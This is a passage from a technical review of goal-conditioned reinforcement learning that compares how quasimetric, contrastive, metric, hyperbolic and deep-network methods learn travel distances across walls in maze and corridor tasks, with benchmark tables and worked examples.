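Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, estimate the shortest route regardless of how the recorded policy behaved. They compare the method to pulling on two objects joined by several chains. However hard one pulls, the objects can move no further apart than the length of the shortest chain. The method pulls states apart in the same way, with recorded transitions as the links:

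maximise the average of d(s, g) over randomly chosen states and goals,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ cost of the step, for every recorded transition from s to s′

By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) is at most the total cost of any recorded path from s to g, so maximising d raises it to the lowest of these costs. Wang and colleagues prove that the result is the negative of the optimal value function if the task is deterministic, the data cover it sufficiently and the network can represent every quasimetric. In practice, training allows a small average violation of the constraint and gives less weight to distances that are already large.

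The network's architecture guarantees the triangle inequality. An encoder maps each state to a vector, and a fixed formula turns two vectors into a distance. A simple formula takes the largest of several terms of the form max(0, x − y), where x is an entry of the start state's vector and y is the matching entry of the destination's. Each term can differ by direction, since it is 2 from 3 to 1 but 0 from 1 to 3. Taking the largest term keeps the triangle inequality and allows the overall distance to differ by direction too. In the corridor with a one-way ledge, the vectors (19, 0) for the lower-left cell and (0, 1) for the goal give the correct distances of 19 steps up and 1 step down.

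Wang and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, a close relative of the car task in which Boyan and Moore's neural network diverged. They divided positions and speeds into a grid of 160 by 160 states, so that they could compute the true values, and collected data with a random policy. These are the scores for reaching nine different states, where a planner that knows the exact dynamics scores 100:

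| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Quasimetric learning | 85.6 |
| The same objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Contrastive learning | 53.8 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | 72.3 |
| Q-learning | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 85.5 |

Maps of the learned values showed that contrastive learning missed the boundaries between states with very different optimal values, and mostly reproduced the values of the random policy. Quasimetric learning recovered the boundaries. This is direct evidence about a barrier, though only in a two-dimensional state space. Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored just as well, but it learned more slowly and missed finer details.

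On three two-dimensional mazes, quasimetric learning averaged 142 for one fixed goal and 163 for random goals, where a score of 100 matches a hand-written controller. Contrastive learning averaged 62 and 151. Wang and colleagues attribute its much lower score on the fixed goal to the data, because the agent that collected them was not trying to reach that goal.

### What each method learns in the corridor

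In the corridor, the differences can be calculated exactly if each network fits its objective perfectly. The table gives the learned distance from the lower-left cell to the goal for three sets of recordings. For contrastive learning, the distance in steps is the d that solves γ^d = p, where p is the probability and γ = 0.9, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives.

| Recorded walks | Regression | Contrastive | Quasimetric |
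|---|---|---|---|
| Straight round the wall to the goal | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Random walks that end at the goal | 380 | 80 | 19 |
| Some walks to the opening, others from there to the goal | no training pair | infinite | 19 |

In the second row, the agent moves forward or back with equal probability. It needs 380 steps on average to reach the goal, and regression learns this number if all recorded pairs count equally. Contrastive learning gives a smaller distance because discounting gives more weight to quick arrivals. Both methods still place the lower-left cell farther from the goal than the goal's true neighbour, which gets a distance of 38 from regression and 4.4 from contrastive learning.

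With these distances the agent would still go the right way, since the corridor has only one route. But far from the goal, neighbouring cells have nearly equal distances. The lower-left cell has a regression distance of 380 and the cell to its right has 378, so an error of half a percent could send the agent into the dead end. In a task with several routes, the distances could also favour the wrong one, because a short passage that the recorded policy rarely used would look long.

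The third row shows whether a method can join pieces of experience, which researchers call stitching. No recorded walk contains both the lower-left cell and the goal, so contrastive learning treats the goal as unreachable from that cell. Quasimetric learning adds the 9 steps from the cell to the opening and the 10 steps from the opening to the goal, for a total of 19.

### Contrastive learning with constraints

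*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines the last two methods so that the agent can stitch even when outcomes are random. Its method, Temporal Metric Distillation, trains a quasimetric network with a contrastive loss and two added constraints. The contrastive loss alone would give the recorded policy's distances.

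The first makes it free to commit to an action, by setting the distance from s to the pair (s, a) to 0. The triangle inequality then gives d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action, so the distance from a state cannot exceed the distance after its best action. The second constraint relates each action to its possible results:

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ E( e^(−d(s′, g)) )

Distances here are in logarithmic units, and each step adds −log γ. The expectation includes failures, so a path counts as longer when it is more likely to fail. In Hartikainen and colleagues' example at γ = 0.9, the two-step path now counts as shorter only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

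Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly enforcing these constraints converges to the optimal distance if the recorded policy covers all states and actions. They tested the method on OGBench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to learn from fixed recordings how to reach goals. The stitching datasets contain only short walks, which the agent must combine, and the teleport mazes make outcomes random. These are success rates in per cent:

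| Task | Temporal Metric Distillation | Contrastive | Quasimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, ordinary data | 81.5 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, stitching | 37.3 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Humanoid robot, large maze, stitching | 23.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Four-legged robot, teleport maze, exploration data | 49.6 | 19.5 | 2.3 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, stitching | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

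The gains are large where the agent has to stitch or handle randomness, as the theory predicts, but the method still almost always fails in the giant maze. For a simple point robot in a teleport maze, an ordinary TD method succeeded in 44.4% of attempts, compared with 29.3% for Temporal Metric Distillation. The second constraint brings back some bootstrapping, because it uses the network's own estimate for the next state as a target.

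*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same limitation of contrastive learning and also uses a quasimetric network for the critic.

### Goals described by their distances

Park and colleagues' dual goal representations describe a goal by the list of its temporal distances from every state, rather than by its coordinates. In the corridor, with the cells in order along the route, the upper-left cell has the list 0, 1, 2, …, 19 and the lower-left cell has 19, 18, 17, …, 0. These lists differ by as much as 19 in a single position, although the cells are adjacent in space. The cell to the right of the upper-left one has the list 1, 0, 1, …, 18, which differs from the upper-left cell's list by 1 in every position.

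A complete list is impossible in a large task. One solution is to measure distances from a limited set of landmark states, as *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes. For their main method, Park and colleagues train a value function of the form

V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g)

and give the vector φ(g) to a separate agent as its description of the goal. They train V with a TD method that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so that the values lean towards the best recorded outcomes.

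On 13 OGBench tasks without images, the new description raised average success from 34% to 41%, with most of the gain coming outside the simplest mazes. The point robot's success rate fell from 78% to 76% in the medium maze and from 52% to 46% in the large one. The four-legged robot's success rate in the large maze rose from 16% to 28%, and that of a robot arm moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%.

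One reason may be that the method changes only the goal input. The second agent still receives its own state as coordinates, so two positions on opposite sides of a wall can still share values. Park and colleagues also tried reading a policy directly from the first network's distances. This raised success from 28% to 58% in the large maze with the four-legged robot, but did worse on the other five tasks. They explain that the simple product form is good enough to describe a goal but often too limited to control the robot.

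### Symmetric embeddings

MetricRL, by Reichlin, Vasco and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces*, uses ordinary Euclidean distance, but between learned vectors. For each recorded transition from s to s′ and another random state s″, its loss is the average of

(‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ − 1)² − λ‖φ(s″) − φ(s)‖

The first term places consecutive states one unit apart, and the second pushes other states away, with a strength set by λ. In practice, Reichlin and colleagues use the logarithm of the second distance, which makes training more stable. The corridor is a chain, so its cells can lie on a straight line, with the goal 19 units from the lower-left cell.

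In most spaces, an embedding cannot match every travel distance exactly. In the earlier block of two by two open cells, diagonally opposite cells should be two units apart, but if the neighbours' vectors are one unit apart, the diagonals cannot both be longer than √2, or about 1.41. Reichlin and colleagues therefore require only that distances have the right order, a property they call distance monotonicity. The square satisfies it because 1.41 is more than 1. They prove that if the whole embedding has this property, an agent that always moves to the state nearest the goal takes an optimal route.

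The test most relevant to barriers used random walks in a large two-dimensional maze. Of the methods compared, only MetricRL gave a low value to a corner that was close to the goal in a straight line but far away through the maze. Reichlin and colleagues then compared MetricRL with quasimetric learning, training the policy the same way for both. They also gave the quasimetric network a reversed copy of every transition, to test how much of MetricRL's advantage came from assuming that the agent can undo every move.

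| Quality of the recorded policy | Quasimetric | Quasimetric with reversed transitions | MetricRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (random) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

With medium or high quality data, the reversed transitions account for most of the advantage. With random data, MetricRL still scores twice as high, and Reichlin and colleagues suggest that Euclidean embeddings are easier to train.

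Assuming symmetric distances causes errors when the agent cannot reverse its moves. If the corridor's wall is a one-way ledge, MetricRL makes the same mistake as an undirected graph, because a recorded drop leads it to place the goal and the lower-left cell at a distance of one. The MountainCar scores show that symmetry hurts performance there, since gravity and speed make many of the car's moves hard to reverse.

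### A smoothness penalty at a wall

Mollified Value Learning, from Viswanath, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mollified Value Learning*, keeps an ordinary goal-conditioned value function and adds a penalty to its TD loss. For each state s, it creates several nearby inputs s′ by adding random Gaussian noise of size δ. It then averages

V(s′, g) − V(s, g) − ‖s′ − s‖

over these inputs and penalises the square of the average if it is positive. (Their pseudocode instead applies the penalty to each input separately.) The value may therefore rise by about 1 for each unit of straight-line distance, but no faster. The theory behind the penalty assumes that the distance d to any goal z satisfies

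|d(x, z) − d(y, z)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

This inequality cannot hold across a thin wall. The corridor's goal is 0 steps from itself and the lower-left cell is 19 steps away, so the left side of the inequality is 19 and the right side is 1. The inequality fails in nine of the ten columns and holds only at the opening. Viswanath and colleagues also assume that the state space is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that the agent can move in any direction at the same speed. Together, these assumptions describe a room without walls, where travel time equals straight-line distance and the inequality is always true.

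The penalty therefore discourages the correct values at a thin wall. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, the goal has a value of 0 and the lower-left cell has a value of −17.4. If the noise moves the input from the lower-left cell to the goal, the value rises by 17.4, and the penalty applies because the rise exceeds 1. A value function equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, regardless of the wall, would incur no penalty.

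How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. If δ is much smaller than the wall's thickness, few noisy inputs land on the other side. In the large maze with the point robot, success was 77% at δ = 0.01 and 79% at 0.1, but only 64% at 10. Very small values also did badly, with 55% success at 0.0001.

The benchmark results are mixed, and the assumption alone does not explain why. With dual goal representations, the penalty raised the point robot's success rate from 76% to 96% in the medium maze and from 46% to 77% in the large one. With ordinary goal coordinates, it lowered the rate from 78% to 70% in the medium maze and from 52% to 48% in the large one. The average over 15 tasks rose from 49% to 55% with dual representations and from 44% to 45% without them.

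Viswanath and colleagues say the penalty removes irregularities from the value function, while the TD loss supplies information about which moves are possible. They acknowledge that Euclidean noise does not account for this. The gains could come from smoother values in open parts of the maze, even if the penalty blurs the values at the walls. Success rates cannot be used to test this explanation, because they do not measure the error on each side of a wall.

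### When the data miss the wall

Every method here learns about barriers from recorded movement, so it has no information about places the agent never visited. If the recordings cover only the corridor's upper row, the network has to extrapolate distances for the lower row from the nearest inputs, which are directly across the wall, so it will probably embed the lower-left cell close to the goal.

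The opposite error occurs if the agent has visited both rows but never passed through the opening. Quasimetric learning then increases the learned distance between the rows without limit, even at the opening, where they are one step apart. A similar error occurs if every recorded walk goes towards the goal, because nothing then limits the learned distances for the return trip.

More exploration can correct both errors. Erraqabi and colleagues trained exploratory skills alongside the embedding in a U-shaped maze with a fixed start in one corner. The embedding first covered the area around the start, then spread along the corridor. Once the agent had explored the whole maze, the embedding flattened out, separating the two arms of the U. Wang and colleagues suggest a more targeted approach, which they did not test, in which the agent tries to travel between two states if the estimated distance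 is small but it has no record of a short path, as with cells on opposite sides of a wall.

Long distances are also harder to learn than short ones, even with good coverage. Discounting flattens the values far from a goal, so converting them to steps magnifies their errors. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the value changes the estimated distance by about 0.1 steps when the goal is ten steps away, but by about 15 steps when it is 500 steps away.

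Seo and Park (2026), in *ChronoForest*, therefore use learned distances only over short ranges. Their planner generates short pieces of path, uses the distance to guide and rank them, and searches for a chain of pieces that connects the start to the goal. On the stitching data for the four-legged robot, it succeeded in 99.3% of attempts in the large maze and 99.5% in the giant one. Temporal Metric Distillation, which uses its learned distance over the whole route, achieved 37.3% and 2.7%. The two methods also differ in how they plan and control the robot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using only short-range distances. It does show that an agent can solve these mazes without accurate long-range distances.

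### Leakage in the distance itself

The network that learns the distances usually receives coordinates as input, so it starts with the same Euclidean similarity as a value network, which brings leakage back. Suppose the wide network from the earlier example trains on the correct distances to the goal for the two cells of the second column, 1 step for the upper cell and 18 for the lower one. After ten updates with the same step size as before, its estimates are 7.9 and 11.1. Their average is correct, but they differ by only 3.2 steps instead of 17.

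An agent that uses these estimates too early will share values across the wall. Training the distances for longer first helps, and the agent can do this before it has found any reward. It can also freeze the embedding before learning values, so that errors in the values do not feed back into it. Contrastive, quasimetric and MetricRL training also push the two cells apart, but here too the network is slow to separate them because their inputs are nearly identical. If the agent learns its distances by TD, as in the main method for dual goal representations, an early error at the wall can also spread to pairs of states far from the wall.

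## Tests on deep networks: whether they learn barriers and whether control improves

An untrained network treats the two sides of a wall as nearly the same place, but training can change this. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2019), Greydanus and Olah warn that such a network may merge the same wrong paths as a Euclidean averager. They suggest that after full training, updates above the barrier in Cliff World should no longer affect the values below it. They did not test this. Their evidence was a picture of the distance a network had learned for a robot arm, which accounted for obstacles and the arm's length. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether deep networks learn barriers, and whether agents reach their goals more often as a result.

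### Deeper critics in a U-shaped maze

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained contrastive critics of very different depths. The critic gives a goal a higher score when the Euclidean distance between the goal's vector and the vector for the agent's state and action is smaller. The agents explored from scratch, without rewards or demonstrations. Most such networks have about four layers, but Wang and colleagues used up to 64 in their main tests, for both the policy and the critic. They kept training stable with normalisation and with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output.

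The most direct evidence about barriers comes from Ant U4-Maze, where a four-legged robot has to move away from the goal before looping round to it. The researchers mapped the learned values over the maze. The critic with four layers gave high values to places near the start, which are close to the goal in a straight line but behind a wall. With 64 layers, the values were highest at the goal and fell gradually along the corridor. The shallow critic showed the leakage that Greydanus and Olah describe, and the deep one was largely free of it. This comparison was visual and covered only one maze, and the researchers did not measure the error against true travel times.

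Deeper networks also performed much better. The scores below are the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal.

| Task | Maze | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant U4-Maze | yes | 11.4 | 286 |
| Ant U5-Maze | yes | 0.97 | 61 |
| Ant Big Maze | yes | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | yes | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid | no | 12.6 | 649 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | no | 308 | 762 |

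Barriers cannot explain all of the benefit of depth. The humanoid's score rose about 50-fold in the U-shaped maze, and just as much in an open arena without walls. With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and it learned to walk upright only with 16 layers. Much of the humanoid's improvement therefore comes from better control of its body.

### Capacity or exploration

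A deeper network might represent the maze better, or it might just help the agent explore more and collect better data. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training three networks at once. One, the collector, controlled the agent and stored its experience. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that experience.

When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. Both learners had the same data, so the difference came from network capacity. When the collector was shallow, both learners did badly. A deep network therefore also needs data that covers the maze well, as one would expect if it learns about walls from recorded movement.

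Depth also helped the agent combine short trips into longer ones. In another test, the robot trained only on starts and goals at most three units apart, then had to reach goals on the other side of a wall. Agents with four layers reached only the nearest goal, four units from the start. Agents with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest, which required crossing the maze's full six-unit span.

The policy network may also limit performance, because an accurate value function is little use if the policy cannot turn it into the right movements. In Ant Big Maze, deepening the policy helped more than deepening the critic, whereas in the arm task deepening the critic helped more.

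Two sets of results limit how widely these findings apply. Three TD methods gained nothing from more than four layers, and some did worse. This fits the earlier evidence that bootstrapping spreads errors, but the experiments did not measure leakage, so they do not show that leakage was the cause. Greater depth also did not reliably help contrastive agents that learned from fixed datasets. In two of three OGBench tasks, performance fell sharply when depth increased from four to 64 layers, and in the third it improved slightly. Learning from another agent's data does not by itself explain the failure, because deep learners benefited from such data in the collector experiment. Wang and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

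### Hyperbolic embeddings

Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, suggest that deep networks use part of their capacity to compensate for an unsuitable distance measure. They keep the contrastive objective but measure the distance between embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space where paths leaving a point in different directions separate much faster than on a flat surface.

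This resembles travel in a maze with branching corridors. If two dead ends are each 10 steps from a junction, the agent has to walk 20 steps between them, even if only a wall separates them. On a flat surface, two points 10 units from a centre, in directions at right angles, are only 14.1 units apart. In hyperbolic space with the researchers' default curvature of 0.5, they are 19.0 units apart, close to the maze's 20. At 1 unit from the centre, the distances are 1.41 and 1.47, so the two spaces are almost the same over short distances. In a maze, too, distances within an open patch of floor are nearly Euclidean, while long routes have to follow the corridors.

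A standard test measures how closely a set of distances resembles those in a tree, a network of branches without loops. Any four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so the difference between them, divided by the largest distance in the set, measures the departure from a tree. At the left end of the two-row corridor, the four cells nearest the wall's end form a square. Their straight-line distances give 0.586, the highest value possible on a flat surface, while their distances in steps give 0.

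Klein and colleagues applied this test to Ant U5-Maze, a larger U-shaped maze. Over longer ranges, the path distances became more tree-like and the straight-line distances less so. A network can still represent the maze without hyperbolic space, because a single corridor can be laid out on a straight line, however often it folds back on itself. Klein and colleagues agree that Euclidean networks can learn such a layout, but they claim that hyperbolic distance makes it easier to learn.

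### Goals at the same straight-line distance

A critic can rank goals fairly well by path length even if it has learned nothing about walls, because goals farther away in a straight line usually have longer paths. To isolate the effect of walls, Klein and colleagues compared state-goal pairs whose straight-line distances fell in the same one-unit range but whose path lengths differed by at least 10 units. They checked how often the critic gave the larger embedding distance to the pair with the longer path. Random ranking would be right half the time, and ranking by straight-line distance would do about as well.

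Over about 81,000 such comparisons, with ten critics of each type, the hyperbolic critics were right more often than the Euclidean ones. The researchers also calculated which direction of movement would most increase the critic's value when a wall blocked the direct line to the goal. This direction tended to point into the wall in Euclidean critics but not in hyperbolic ones. Both types had 16 layers and used the same objective, which makes this stronger evidence about barriers than a difference in success rates.

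Performance improved most in the humanoid mazes. In Humanoid U-Maze, a hyperbolic agent with 64 layers stayed at the goal for 240 steps, while a Euclidean agent with 1,024 layers stayed for about 100. The hyperbolic agent also trained more than 12 times faster and had about a thirteenth as many parameters. Klein and colleagues took the Euclidean result from the earlier study's published curves, and that study also lists an average of 159 steps for its network with 64 layers. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, although 240 exceeds both figures.

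Hyperbolic distance also helped with fixed recordings, where extra depth had not. These are some of the success rates in per cent:

| Task | Euclidean | Hyperbolic critic | Hyperbolic critic and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16.9 | 28.0 | 38.7 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze, stitching | 43.7 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, stitching | 17.6 | 21.2 | 22.6 |
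| Humanoid, large maze | 23.5 | 20.5 | 24.9 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 5.9 | 10.7 | 16.8 |

In the giant mazes, about half of the gain came from the policy network, which outputs actions and does not estimate a distance. That half must have another source, possibly the extra regularisation that the researchers applied to the hyperbolic policy.

The method did not help where straight-line distance was already right. In the open humanoid arena, the default curvature lowered performance, and the hyperbolic agent matched the Euclidean one only when the space was almost flat. In two of the ant mazes, flattening the space removed the advantage. No single curvature was best everywhere, and Klein and colleagues found it difficult to adjust the curvature during training. However, the hyperbolic agent outperformed the Euclidean one in an open arena where the ant pushes a ball. Klein and colleagues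 suggest that this is because the ant has to follow curved paths to get behind the ball.

Hyperbolic distance is also symmetric, so it cannot represent one-way moves such as a drop from a ledge. Klein and colleagues propose combining it with a quasimetric. Wang and colleagues found that deeper networks could also help with a quasimetric distance, but performance in Ant U5-Maze was poor.

### An agent that vaults the wall

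At a depth of 256 layers, Wang and colleagues' humanoid got through the U-shaped maze by throwing itself over the wall instead of going round it. Some agents folded forward and launched themselves from that position, while others sat on the wall and wriggled across. Wang and colleagues present this as a new capability. Klein and colleagues saw a Euclidean agent with only 16 layers vault the wall too, but it fell on landing, which ended the episode. They attribute the vault to a preference for straight lines, and consider it undesirable because the agent reaches the goal without learning to stay there. Their hyperbolic agent, by contrast, walked round the corner and stood at the goal.

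Whether a wall is a barrier depends on what the agent's body can do. Suppose the agent in the corridor can jump from the lower-left cell to the goal in two steps, but the jump succeeds only with probability p and ends the episode if it fails. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, jumping is worth 0.81p and walking round is worth 0.135, so jumping is better if p is above about 1/6. A high value beside the wall would then be correct, although it would look like leakage on a map.

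The better route also depends on the reward, even if the wall and the agent's body stay the same. Suppose every jump succeeds, but the agent falls on landing and the episode ends after one step at the goal. If the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, jumping is worth 0.81. Walking is worth 1.35, because the agent can stay at the goal and collect a discounted total of 10 once it arrives.

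Path lengths computed from a map of the walls are only a proxy for temporal distance. They identify leakage correctly when the agent cannot cross a wall, but if it can sometimes vault one, a test would also have to measure how long the crossing takes and how often it succeeds.

### A better distance with the same success

An agent can have a better sense of distance without reaching its goals more often. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, changed how a contrastive agent's policy receives its goal. A raw goal position is misleading behind a wall, because the difference in coordinates points straight through it. They replace the position with two quantities from the critic's goal embedding ψ:

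direction = (ψ(goal) − ψ(current position)) / distance

distance = ‖ψ(goal) − ψ(current position)‖

While collecting data, the agent aims for waypoints it selects from places it has visited. During evaluation, it aims directly for the final goal.

The researchers compared the learned distances with shortest paths in a U-shaped maze with a simple point robot. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all pairs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. These are averages over five trained critics of each type:

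| Measure | Ordinary contrastive agent | Direction-conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with path length | 0.471 | 0.756 |
| Rank correlation with straight-line distance | 0.456 | 0.690 |
| Correct first move where the direct line is wrong | 64.7% | 70.9% |
| Success, averaged over training | 0.846 | 0.847 |

The new critics ordered path lengths much better, but success was almost identical. This is partly because the distances improved in general, rather than specifically at the wall. The correlation with straight-line distance rose almost as much, and the test of first moves improved by only six percentage points, with large variation between critics. A critic can order path lengths better over the whole maze and still get the order wrong beside the wall, where the agent has to choose its next move. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues found the reverse, with values that had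 larger errors producing better policies.

The waypoints may also have hidden a benefit of the direction input. In a separate comparison in the same maze, average success was 0.885 with the direction input alone, 0.854 with both the direction input and waypoints, and 0.846 for the ordinary agent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, so they do not establish whether the waypoints hid a benefit. In an open room, however, adding waypoints clearly slowed learning.

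The policies used the learned direction. In a U-shaped maze with a wheeled robot, they succeeded in 45.8% of attempts with that direction and 0.2% when the researchers reversed it. The direction-conditioned agent had a higher final success rate than the ordinary agent on seven of nine larger tasks. Success rose from 40.8% to 55.0% in a U-shaped maze with a four-legged robot, and from 0% to 8.4% with a humanoid. The largest gain, from 4.4% to 55.4%, came in a task with no maze, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder. An ordinary agent with the same number of parameters reached only 4.7% there, so network size was not the cause. In a task where the robot moves a ball, success fell from 22.6% to 12.9%.

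### Perfect distances as a description of the goal

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* supplies the agent with exact distances, which removes the uncertainty about how well a network has learned them. The researchers used OGBench mazes, where they could compute shortest paths with a simple search. They described each goal by its path distances from 256 landmarks, or 64 for the point robot, in the style of dual goal representations. They kept the rest of the agent the same.

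Most of the experiments used GCIVL, which learns values by TD and then trains a policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those that increased the value. In the large maze with the four-legged robot (antmaze-large), it succeeded in 30.0% of attempts with exact distances and 32.2% with learned ones. When the researchers replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each maze cell, it succeeded in 31.9%. The random numbers identify the goal's cell but contain no information about its distance.

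Exact and learned distances showed no clear difference in six of nine combinations of task and method. Exact distances were better in two and worse in one. The largest difference was a gain of 19.5 percentage points for a contrastive agent in a medium maze with a point robot. Over the five GCIVL tasks, exact distances averaged 48% and learned distances 51%.

The researchers also added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances. One type of noise affected only the most distant quarter of the entries. At its strongest, it left nearby goals in almost perfect order but partly reversed the order of distant ones, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Success in the large maze fell by 6.4 percentage points with GCIVL and 5.1 with the contrastive method, but neither drop was statistically clear. The researchers do not claim that distance has no effect, because the margins of error allow differences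 of more than five points.

### The same information on the agent's side

Success changed dramatically when the researchers attached the same kind of code to the agent's own state instead of the goal. Each maze cell again had a fixed list of 256 numbers, and the agent received the list for the cell it was in. These are GCIVL's success rates in the large maze, in per cent:

| Code | Describing the goal | Added to the agent's state |
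|---|---|---|
| Exact path distances | 30.0 | 64.7 |
| Random numbers | 31.9 | 71.5 |
| Exact distances with strong noise in distant entries | 23.6 | 77.6 |
| Exact distances with strong noise everywhere | no clear change | 84.5 |

Describing the agent's position with random numbers more than doubled success, although describing the goal with them had made no difference. Exact path distances were the weakest of the state codes, 6.8 percentage points below random numbers. That gap was within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that exact distances gave no advantage over random numbers. The contrastive agent also improved with exact distances, from 80.8% to 89.9%.

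These codes require a map of the maze. Fourier features need only the agent's two coordinates, so the researchers tried adding 256 sine and cosine waves of its position to the input. Success rose from 32.2% to 83.9% in the large maze and roughly doubled for a humanoid in a medium maze. When the goal was given as plain coordinates, success in the large maze still rose from 15.7% to 71.0%. Learned goal distances added another 12.9 points once the agent's position was clear.

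Several simpler explanations for the gain failed. Doubling the width of the policy network had no effect. Rescaling the two coordinates to match the other inputs reduced success to 7.1%, so the gain did not come from a more convenient numerical scale.

### Separating states or spacing them correctly

These results may mean that an agent mainly needs to tell places apart. If each corridor cell is described by a list of its path distances to all 20 cells, the lower-left cell's list is a Euclidean distance of 4.5 from that of its neighbour along the row and 51.6 from that of the goal. If each cell is instead described by 20 random numbers with a variance of 1, any two lists are about 6.3 apart. Both descriptions separate cells on opposite sides of the wall, but only the path distances place neighbouring cells closer together than distant ones.

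Giving neighbouring cells similar descriptions helps them share values, which was the original reason for using travel distance. But a policy may need different actions in neighbouring cells, for example at a corner. The researchers attribute the weakness of exact distances to a related problem, that the distances change smoothly and almost linearly from one cell to the next. The best state code combined exact distances with strong noise, which suggests that some spacing may help if the cells are also distinct, though the comparison was not designed to test this.

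The Fourier results complicate this reading. The researchers compared waves about 8.5, 2.1 and 0.5 cells long, and the longest worked best. Long waves keep neighbouring places similar and distinguish only distant ones. The result also counts against spectral bias as the explanation, because a network that had difficulty fitting sharp changes should benefit from shorter waves.

These features also contain no information about walls. With waves of 8.5 cells, two positions two cells apart have a similarity of about a half, whether the cell between them is floor or wall. The improvement must therefore come from something other than a correct distance across barriers. It may have come because position was too small a part of the input. Only two of the 29 numbers in the four-legged robot's state give its position. The point robot's state has four numbers, two of them for position, and the interventions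 did not help it.

A second reading is that correct distances would help, but these agents fail to use them. An exact goal code lists the distance from each landmark to the goal. To find its own distance, the agent also has to know how far it is from each landmark:

d(s, g) = minimum over landmarks a of ( d(s, a) + d(a, g) )

An ordinary network that receives coordinates and 256 distances side by side has to learn this calculation from examples. The researchers also tested a cross-attention design, in which the agent's state determines how much weight the network gives each landmark. With this design in both the policy and the value function, exact distances raised success from 30.0% to 63.2%, while learned distances raised it only from 32.2% to 36.1%. The accuracy of the distances therefore mattered for networks with this design.

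Even then, the network did not appear to calculate shortest paths. It gave more weight to landmarks near the goal than to those on the best route. Cross-attention also added little once the agent had a state code, so the researchers concluded that it mainly provides another description of the agent's position. This conclusion does not explain why cross-attention worked so much better with exact distances than with learned ones.

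Even if a network can calculate distances, discounting could prevent the agent from using them, because the values that train the policy may not indicate which moves bring a distant goal closer. Dutenhefner and colleagues measured how well differences in learned values correlated with actual progress towards a goal. In mazes with a point robot, ordinary one-step values lost almost all of this correlation before the goal was halfway across the range of distances tested. Treating eight steps as one transition preserved a correlation of about 0.5 at twice that distance.

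Both readings remain possible. In the work on goal and state codes, the researchers say they do not know why making positions more distinct helps so much. The codes did not help on tasks where a robot arm moves objects, and they were not tested on images. The researchers also do not claim to beat hierarchical methods, which divide a long route into shorter ones. The codes were part of the input to the whole agent, so success rates alone cannot show how much of the gain came from more accurate values and how much from a policy better able to tell positions apart.

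### Path distance in the reward

A test from November 2026 supplied path distance through the reward instead, so the agent did not have to extract it from a code. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used potential-based shaping, which adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. The potential Φ is higher for states closer to the goal and 0 once the episode ends. Over a complete episode, the discounted additions sum to the same amount whichever route the agent takes, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

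In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, divided by the lower-left cell's distance to the goal. With straight-line distance, an agent in that cell receives 0.1 for pushing against the wall and −0.27 for moving right, which is the correct move. With path distance, pushing against the wall still gives 0.1, but moving right gives 0.15, so the correct move now gives more.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents on small grids where a line of lava or a wall had a single opening. The agents saw only the squares around them, and each condition had ten runs. On the lava grids, agents clearly learned faster with path-based shaping than with either the original reward or straight-line shaping. Straight-line shaping gave no detectable improvement over the original reward, and it more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

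On the grids with a wall, some agents with path-based shaping and the smaller field of view moved in loops and never learned the task. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small bonus this shaping gives for standing still. The same bonus is why an agent receives 0.1 for pushing against the corridor's wall. Shifting the potential turned the bonus into a penalty, but the loops remained.
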